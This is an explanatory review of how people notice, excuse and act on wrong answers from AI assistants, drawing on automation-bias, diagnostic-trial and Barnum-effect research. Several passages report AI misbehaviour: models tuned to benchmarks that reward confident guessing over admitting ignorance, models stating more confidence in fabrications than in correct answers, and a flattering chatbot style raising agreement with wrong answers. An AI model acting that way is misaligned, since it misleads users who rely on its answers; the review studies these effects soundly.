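# How Users Explain Away AI Errors and Why Assistants Fail to Own Them

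## What happens between an AI error and the user's next decision

AI assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give wrong answers. How much harm a wrong answer does depends on the user as well as the model. The user may catch the mistake, miss it, excuse it, or blame their own question. Psychologists and computer scientists were studying people's trust in machines well before chatbots appeared, and they now apply many of the same concepts to assistants.

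Suppose a traveller asks an assistant when the last train home leaves. The assistant answers 22:40. The train in fact leaves at 22:14. Events can then run like this:

1. The assistant errs, by giving the wrong time.
2. The traveller notices or does not. She may look at the operator's timetable, or she may find an empty platform.
3. If she notices, she finds a cause. Perhaps the assistant made the time up, perhaps the timetable changed last week, perhaps she forgot to mention that it was Sunday.
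4. Her trust in the assistant falls, or it stays where it was.
5. The assistant responds, if she tells it what happened. It may admit the error, defend the answer or pass over the matter.
6. She decides whether to ask it about tomorrow's train.

People skip stages and change their order. A traveller who shares a taxi home that night never learns that the time was wrong, so she reaches the last stage with her trust intact. Another complains to the assistant before deciding what caused the error, and its reply becomes part of her evidence. Jay Stevens, who runs the tour operator Wayfairer Travel, learned of an error when it left him stranded on a ski trip to Japan that he had asked ChatGPT to plan. Travel Weekly's *Is AI coming for tour operator and travel advisor jobs?* recounts that ChatGPT did well at finding hot-spring baths but misread a bus schedule.

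Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested most of this cycle in an experiment. Lay participants each answered 30 school science questions, and doctors each made 30 diagnoses. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence figure, gave a final answer, learned the right one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Unlike the traveller in the taxi, they always learned the right answer straight away. In ordinary use, people get that feedback only some of the time, so their trust can stay high simply because they haven't learned of an error.

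### Trust and reliance

Srinivasan and Thomason use a 2004 definition of trust from the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who described it as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as accepting the answer or walking to the station in time for a 22:40 train.

People's reliance on an assistant can differ from their trust in it because other things also affect what they do. Someone who doubts an assistant may still use it when nothing better is available. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI systems as prone to making things up and weak at mathematics, but relied on them heavily because the systems were always available and nobody would see them ask a stupid question. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less because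 they feared looking incompetent. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty also change how much people rely on an AI system, without changing how much they trust it.

The correlation between trust and reliance depends partly on how researchers measure them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately with following the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in it. Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between a participant's latest trust rating and the chance of switching to the AI's answer on the next problem. But they grouped the decisions by trust rating and then correlated the group averages, which averages out most of the differences between people and between problems.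 Their participants also rated their trust after every problem. Both results are consistent with trust affecting reliance on average but predicting any one person's behaviour rather poorly.

Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show whether people rely on the *right* answers. Researchers have to count people's decisions to measure that. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

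### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. As rates:

- overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, to a user who accepts 95% of all answers and can't tell which are right.

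| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 76 | 4 (underreliance) | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 19 (overreliance) | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is 19 out of 20, or 95%. The underreliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The user handled 77 of the 100 answers well, and 19 of the 23 failures were wrong answers that the user accepted.

The user could become more sceptical until she accepts 80% of answers, the same share that the assistant gets right. If she still cannot tell which answers are wrong, she now accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. She avoids three more wrong answers but rejects twelve more right ones, so the number she handles well drops from 77 to 68. The trade is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right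 one. That is surely true for a last train, where needless doubt means a minute spent checking the timetable and misplaced confidence means a night at the station. For most everyday questions the ratio is lower, and general scepticism helps less than being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Experiments show the same trade-off between accepting an AI's errors and rejecting its correct answers. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. People who trusted chatbots more did better on the questions the chatbot got right and worse on those it got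 wrong.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 95% in the table, because researchers disagree about which decisions to count. Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases in which the person's own first answer differed from the AI's. Suppose the traveller already believed that the train left at 22:40. Her acceptance of the assistant's 22:40 is overreliance under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, but it does not count under the newer "appropriateness" view, because the advice changed nothing. Ten of their 22 studies took the traditional view and ten the newer one. The newer measure isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires a first answer to compare against. People often turn to an assistant because they have no answer, and the simple rates suit that case better. Both measures assume that a user accepts or rejects an answer whole, but a real reply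 may give the right platform and the wrong time.

### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, given the text so far, and the program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the model's internal numbers in two broad stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of text so that its probabilities match the patterns there. In post-training, they adjust it towards helpful and accurate replies. The model has no separate store of verified facts, though many assistants can search the web and base their answers on the results.

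*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a procedure yields plausible falsehoods even from error-free training text. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, so models learn it almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If it appeared in the training text once or never, the model has nothing to generalise from, though it has learned very well how birthdays are written. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season but all in the correct form, which is most of what a reader can judge.

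Post-training could in principle teach models to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore scores better on average than a blank, so developers who tune models to do well on these tests end up rewarding guesses.

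Web search prevents some of these errors but introduces others. While writing questions for their experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that chatbots with search still failed when several web pages each matched part of a question but none matched all of it. A timetable with separate Sunday and holiday columns can cause a similar error.

The evidence is divided on whether users can judge an answer by how sure the assistant sounds. Researchers often score stated confidence by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.96 and 0.94 for two model families on 100 trivia questions, but with only nine and eight errors to judge by. In *Epistemic Observability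 in Language Models* (2026), four families of open models scored between 0.28 and 0.36 because they reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that 30 models state in words with the probabilities they compute internally. The two were only weakly related on average, and more closely on easier items. Stated confidence evidently carries information in some settings, but a traveller reading "22:40" cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

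Earlier text also shapes each answer, because the program feeds the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, back into the model with every new message. The wrong train time is therefore part of the input for the next reply, and if the traveller asks whether she has time for dessert, the assistant will probably calculate from 22:40. Some assistants also have memory, which means they store facts or inferences about a user and reuse them in later conversations. With memory, the traveller doesn't have to name her home station each time, but a wrong assumption can also carry over into conversations where nobody has stated it.

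### Errors a user can check, and errors a user cannot

A user can spot some mistakes immediately and without an outside source, such as when an assistant wrongly assumes that she has children or still lives in her old city. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged writers' ages from their prose, and the models that were most wrong reported confidence of 73% to 88%. A stranger might believe those judgements, but the writers would know they were wrong.

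A diagnosis is at the other extreme. The patient usually lacks the knowledge to test it, and the outcome may come late or be ambiguous, since many complaints clear up even when the diagnosis is wrong. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) similarly distinguishes chatbot answers, which users can often compare quickly with other sources, from the output of many decision-support systems, which nobody can verify when the decision is made. The train time falls in between, because it is easy to check but she has to think of checking it.

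Many people don't check AI answers against other sources. Yazan and colleagues let participants use any source they liked and recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. The questions were hard, and search results for them included tempting wrong answers.

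Records of everyday use suggest the same thing, though less conclusively. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an automated classifier to sort 368,644 user replies to answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, users carried on without doing either, though some may have looked elsewhere first, and many of the answers were no doubt right. The answers gave users little to inspect. While 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% included a web address. In Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the share in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude had produced something like a document or code. A finished look may discourage questions, but users may also have tested the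 code by running it, which a transcript would not show.

A user can revise her trust in an assistant only from answers she eventually learns were right or wrong, and those are a skewed sample. If she can check its answers about trains but not its diagnoses, an assistant that is reliable about trains and poor at diagnosis will look reliable to her. An assistant that keeps getting her home city wrong may lose her trust on medical questions it would have answered well.

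### Flags and admissions

An assistant can flag a claim or assumption as doubtful before the user has found anything wrong, for example, by saying "I have assumed you are travelling on a weekday." It can also admit that something it said or did was wrong, with or without an apology, typically after the user complains.

A flag can still change the decision at hand, because the traveller can look up the Sunday timetable before she leaves the restaurant. But a flag is useful only if it is selective. If an assistant flagged all 100 of its answers, the flags would not help the user find the 20 that were wrong, and the standing notice that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness. To flag selectively, an assistant needs some signal of which claims are shaky as it answers, and its stated confidence is an unevenly reliable one. Users' response to doubt also seems modest. Biswas and Lin found that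 users were about 10% more likely to check an answer, relative to accepting it, when it contained hedged language, though the hedge itself may not have caused the difference.

Admitting an error requires less foresight from the assistant, since the user has often already supplied the correction. The admission comes too late for the 22:14, so it can affect only how she interprets the mistake and whether she asks again. She may take it as a sign that the assistant is honest about its errors, which would make her more likely to ask again, or as confirmation that it makes them, which would make her less likely to.

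## Why people accept wrong answers from automated systems

Research on this question began in aircraft cockpits. By the 1990s, onboard computers calculated routes, monitored the engines and did much of the flying. The aviation industry had introduced them largely to reduce human error, but psychologists working with NASA found that the computers also created opportunities for new errors. The psychologists attributed these to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong.

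### The cockpit experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. According to Skitka in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. This happened 100 times over the eight flights.

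Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of the 100 events, no prompt for six and a false instruction for six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person overlooks something because the system did not report it. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six false instructions. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is called a commission error.

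Chatbot users can make both kinds of error. A traveller makes a commission error if she walks to the station for a 22:40 train that the assistant told her about but that does not exist. If the assistant gives the right time but leaves out that buses are replacing trains that night, and she doesn't look any further, she makes an omission error even though nothing in the reply is false.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly on average, against 83.7 for those without it. They handled about eleven more events correctly where the aid was right, and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, which is far from certain, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation also treats every event as equally important, although an engine fire matters more than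 most.

The students underrated the aid but followed it anyway. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain these errors. Commission errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility (r = 0.66). However, the students answered that question after the flights, so some may have been making sense of what they had just done.

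Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises the explanations that Skitka and colleagues proposed. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. They work less hard in a group than alone, and may treat the computer as a member of the group. They feel less responsible for a task they share. They also tend to obey authorities, and a computer that seems cleverer than its user can look like one. The experiment showed that people made the errors, but it could not show how much each tendency contributed.

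Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system announced an engine fire that had not happened. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down in response to the message. Afterwards, they wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a study of computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, which suggests that people's own reports of whether they checked are unreliable.

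### Attention, training and accountability

Attention is central to Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's account in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, mainly when several tasks compete for their limited attention and they withdraw it from whatever the machine seems to be handling. The longer the machine runs without trouble, the more sensible this seems. Attention can also lapse while people are looking at the right gauge, so that they see the reading without taking it in.

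This account fits the omission errors well, since the students were busy steering. But if the aid let them move attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved. In the 1999 experiment, Skitka found no significant improvement, and students with the aid rated the work as just as difficult as those without it did. Perhaps they didn't use the freed attention for anything in particular.

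Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the cockpit research suggests that training can reduce it somewhat. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated the simulator task with students working alone or in pairs. They told one group that it *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that it *must*. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Skitka reports that, out of six false instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the others.

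Nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors, likely because a trained person can be suspicious of a false instruction but has no cue to look when the aid gives no alert. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no measurable effect on either kind of error, and neither did adding a second crew member whose duties included watching for problems.

Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces people's errors when they use automated systems. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this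 finding was post hoc, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Most professionals may also already feel accountable enough that an experimenter's demand adds little.

### Doctors and planted errors

Unlike a cockpit alarm, chatbot advice comes with reasons, and a person usually has to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors would still follow such advice when it was wrong. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

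Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

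Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. The score therefore measured reasoning as well as the final answer.

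| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The raw gap in reasoning scores was 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). These averages probably understate the harm from a single wrong recommendation. If the planted errors affected scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average. Physicians who never opened ChatGPT presumably lost nothing, so the loss among those who read the bad advice would be larger still.

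Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from accepting wrong AI answers. The study could not measure whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard on 72 physicians who had AI training.

The drop in scores does not by itself show a bias towards *automation*, because wrong information can mislead people whatever its source. A confident colleague or a misprinted textbook might have done the same harm. Both groups in the trial had ChatGPT and differed only in whether its advice contained errors, so the trial cannot show whether the same errors from another source would have misled people less.

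To distinguish automation bias from the ordinary effect of wrong information, researchers would need two more groups of doctors who believed that a human colleague had written the recommendations. One group would receive the same flawed recommendations that were attributed to ChatGPT, and the other would receive the error-free version. Researchers could then compare how much the errors lowered scores for each source. If scores fell equally, the effect would not be specific to automation. If they fell more under ChatGPT's name, that would show that doctors give extra weight to a machine's errors.

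When people given good advice score higher than people given bad advice, the gap may come both from good advice raising scores and from bad advice lowering them. Only a comparison with people who got no advice would show how much each contributed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline. That comparison doesn't show whether a human adviser's mistake would have done less harm.

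The same objection applies to the commission errors in the 1999 experiment, since nobody there received false instructions from a person. It applies less to the omission errors, where students with an aid received no wrong information but still missed events that students without one caught. But a usually reliable human lookout might have made them just as inattentive.

If people defer to machines in particular, teaching them about machines or changing how a machine presents itself should help. If they would accept a plausible wrong statement just as readily from any source, how often the assistant is right and how easily users can check its answers matter more.

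### Not checking, deferring, and being unable to check

Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it can obscure how many different mechanisms cause these errors. They argued that the favoured remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all the causes. At least three situations should be distinguished for someone using an AI assistant. She may never look at other evidence, she may look at it and still accept the assistant's answer, or she may have no evidence she can use.

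The omission errors in the 1999 study are the clearest case of people not checking. Students without an aid caught 97% of the same events, so the gauges were easy enough to read. The aid gave no instruction during these events, so the students who missed them had nothing to defer to. They must have failed to look at the gauges, or to look attentively.

Commission errors are more ambiguous, because a student who obeys a false instruction may have ignored the gauges or read them and disbelieved them. Skitka tried to tell these two cases apart with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to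 +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When the reliabilities differed, most students followed the more reliable source.

Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also produced averages close to zero. Since people who had both readings in front of them showed no general preference for the computer, Skitka inferred that the students in the simulator had followed false instructions because they had not checked. The inference is reasonable but indirect. Printed reliability figures make the right choice unusually obvious, and the average combined some students who leaned towards the computer with others who leaned towards the gauges. In the car and power plant scenarios, participants also preferred whichever source recommended action. The aid's false prompts in the simulator always told students to act, so this preference may have caused some of their commission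 errors.

Yazan and colleagues tracked whether participants checked a chatbot's answers by recording the web pages they opened. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and a button beneath it opened a Google search. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary website or consult another AI tool. They were more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot, which is a weak way to check its own answer. However, the researchers measured trust at the end, so some participants may have reported low trust *because* they had checked and found errors.

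Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They did visit ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. People also did not describe their own habits very accurately. In written comments, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked under certain conditions. Only 54 had opened ordinary websites for some questions and not others, though some of the rest may have been selective in their use of AI tools.

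The same experiment offers evidence that some people check an answer and still defer to the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which gave the same answers in a friendlier style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Warmth therefore seems to have affected how people weighed the answer rather than whether they checked it.

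That finding needs replicating. Warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by almost as much as with wrong ones, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect across all answers was not significant either (p = 0.077). Warmth may therefore make people slightly more likely to agree with a chatbot in general, and the data do not show that it is especially persuasive when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. Yazan and colleagues describe the influence as subconscious, mainly because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions.

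Radiologists appear to defer to AI suggestions even though they have to look at a mammogram to rate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

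These radiologists often gave the machine's answer even though the images in front of them contained evidence against it. Some may have seen that evidence and overruled their own judgment. Others may have looked less closely after reading the suggestion, as Parasuraman and Manzey describe. The final ratings don't show which happened. Experience also made a large difference, which suggests that part of the problem was limited skill in judging the images.

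Being unable to check an answer is the least studied of the three situations, although it is usual for patients asking about a diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to check, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students who worked through cases with a chatbot did not reliably recognise when it had helped or misled them. Both results fit the idea that people accept some errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them. But trainees also differ from specialists in confidence and status, either of which could make them defer.

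People who check a chatbot's answer with a search engine can still miss an error. Yazan and colleagues asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a list on Wikipedia also placed Venezuela ahead of Colombia. The researchers had deliberately chosen wrong answers of this kind, so a quick check could make a person more confident in an error.

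People who knew more about AI and chatbots did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found. A cleaner test of this third situation would give the same people equally plausible wrong answers to questions they could settle from a reliable source and to questions they could not. If they accepted many more errors on the second kind even when they tried to check both, telling them to check more often would do little good.

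## How people make wrong statements about themselves fit

A user should easily spot a wrong statement about whether she has children or which city she lives in, but many statements about a person are less definite. If someone tells her that she seems confident but has private doubts, she will probably think of an occasion when it was true. People judge a vague or flattering description accurate because they supply the meaning themselves, and then they credit its source with insight. Psychologists call this personal validation, or the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who attributed his success to offering something for everyone.

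### One personality sketch for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration in Forer's introductory psychology class. His 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and the hopes and ambitions of their ideal person. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Another described the reader as sociable at some times and reserved at others.

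The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. They also marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

They were probably right about most of these. Thirty-eight of the 39, for example, agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. But they were wrong to conclude that the questionnaire had revealed this. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5, and these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The harshest critic accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

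Forer then revealed the trick. Three weeks later, he asked the 32 students who were present to write down their original ratings from memory. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, half remembered giving it a lower mark, and no student remembered giving a higher mark than they actually had. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Whatever the reason, users who have learned that an AI made an error may give a similarly flattering answer when a researcher asks whether they believed it.

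*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed later experiments that varied the sketch and how people received it. It found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. In most studies, people also accepted a description more readily when told it was "for you" rather than true of people in general. In two studies, it made no significant difference whether the sketch seemed to come from a computer or a human scorer. This is a small piece of evidence on whether people defer to machines in particular, which the doctors' trial left open.

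Dickson and Kelly also objected to the idea that people who accept such sketches must be gullible. People accept many of the statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with. If Forer's students had been able to see one another's sketches, they would have known at once that the questionnaire had not distinguished between them.

### How clients help a fortune teller

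Fortune tellers can do better than a fixed sketch because they can watch and listen to the client. The psychologist Ray Hyman read palms for money as a teenager and came to believe in it. A friend then suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their palms indicated, and the readings were just as successful. *Cold Reading* (Hyman, 1977) explains how this can happen. Cold reading is a way of persuading strangers that one knows all about them. The reader starts with statements that fit most people, watches how the client reacts, and pursues whatever gets a response. Many of the statements are really questions, and the client often answers with details that the reader later repeats as discoveries.

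Hyman thought that even an unskilled reader could succeed by giving a plausible reason why the reading should fit, because "the client will do the rest." His most important advice was to make the client responsible in advance for interpreting the reading. The reader warns that the message may not come through exactly, and asks the client to reinterpret it in terms of their own life. A miss then counts as the client's failure to interpret the statement. When a statement hits, the client later remembers the specific event they thought of and credits the reader with describing it.

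Clients also forget how much they said. Hyman watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked about three quarters of the time. Afterwards, she insisted she had not spoken a word, and praised the reader for telling her things she had told the reader herself.

Hyman describes a client who remembered a wrong prediction and still thought well of the fortune teller who made it, although people often say that clients remember the hits and forget the misses. The fortune teller had told the client, a patient of Sigmund Freud's, that she would have twins. She never had children, but years later she still spoke of the fortune teller in glowing terms. Freud concluded that the prediction had pleased her because she had badly wanted children at the time.

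Understanding any message requires people to fill gaps from what they already know, and Hyman thought a cold reading exploits this ability rather than clients' stupidity. He described an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people explained a personal problem to a counsellor in another room and then asked yes-or-no questions about it. The counsellor's answers came from a table of random numbers, but the typical participant still felt sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and given sound advice.

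### Invented predictions from an AI

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would believe invented predictions that supposedly came from an AI. The 238 participants gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. The researchers told them that astrology, personality psychology and an AI model would each be used to predict from this information how they would invest in future.

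In fact, the researchers had written the predictions beforehand. All three predictions described a randomly chosen half of the participants as rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half as impulsive investors who would earn below-average returns. The three varied somewhat in wording but differed mainly in their openings, which mentioned the Moon and Saturn, a Myers-Briggs profile or the "digital echo of your actions". Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness.

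In the statistical model, positive predictions attributed to AI had a baseline validity rating of 5.10. Predictions attributed to astrology were rated 0.66 points lower, and those attributed to personality psychology were rated about the same as AI's.

People who believed the astrology and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI one. All three predictions told a given participant the same thing, so someone who considers herself a rational investor has a good reason to agree with that description each time, even if she doesn't believe in astrology. Lee and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as "rational superstition", meaning that people trust AI for much the same reasons they believe in horoscopes.

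Participants with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI predictions as more valid. Those one standard deviation above average (a typical distance from the average) gave ratings about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. People with a more positive attitude to AI or more interest in their own investing behaviour also gave higher ratings, by roughly 0.3 points for the same relative difference. Conscientious people and older people gave slightly lower ratings. These effects are all modest, and participants filled in most of the questionnaires after judging the predictions, so their judgements could have influenced their questionnaire answers.

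Analytical thinking had no significant effect on how valid participants found the predictions. The study measured it by combining their scores on four trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second, with how much they said they enjoyed hard thinking. Familiarity with AI, astrology or personality psychology had no significant effect either. This makes sense if people accept such predictions by finding examples that fit, since analytical thinkers can do that at least as well as anyone else.

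Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Validation Effect in LLMs*, compared the positive and negative predictions. They report that participants found the positive ones 36% more valid, 42% more personalised, 27% more reliable and 22% more useful. The data came from the same 238 people, so this is a second analysis rather than independent confirmation. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gives the average ratings across all three sources:

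| | Positive predictions | Negative predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

The averages are easier to interpret than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. The 36% increase comes from comparing adjusted validity ratings of 5.20 and 3.83. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same ratings would have been 4.20 and 2.83, a 48% increase. People also did not believe everything, since the average ratings for negative predictions were below the neutral point of 4 on all four measures.

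Flattery could explain the gap between positive and negative predictions, but so could the positive ones being closer to the truth, or to what participants had reason to believe. Participants had just played ten rounds of an investment game, and many may have noticed that they played it carefully. Dickson and Kelly describe the same problem in older experiments, where making a statement more or less favourable also changes how many people it fits. The gap was about as large for astrology and personality psychology as for AI, so nothing suggests that people are especially open to flattery from an AI.

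### Vague predictions and specific false facts

Belief in invented predictions is only indirect evidence of how users treat a specific false fact. Participants could not check how their portfolios would perform in the long run, and almost anyone can remember making both a rational decision and an impulsive one. But if an assistant tells a woman who lives in Bristol that she lives in Leeds, she has nothing to interpret. The participants also read a prepared paragraph instead of talking with an AI, so they could not dispute it or ask where it came from.

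Older research suggests that people are better at rejecting specific errors. Dickson and Kelly point out that few people would accept the statement that they have one brown eye and one grey, and they cite evidence that people can often easily tell true feedback from false when it is specific. In a partial exception they mention, students accepted some specific but inaccurate feedback, though not very strongly.

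A statement such as "you avoid conflict at work" can be false, but it leaves more room for interpretation than a statement about eye colour and less than a vague horoscope. In experiments that Dickson and Kelly review, Greene and colleagues gave students their real personality test results alongside a reversed version. Senior and graduate students could reliably pick out the real one. Second-year students could not in the first experiment, though only 17 took part. They could in the second, but they recognised their aptitude test results more reliably than their personality results. A user may therefore notice an assistant's mistake about her mathematical ability more quickly than one about her temperament.

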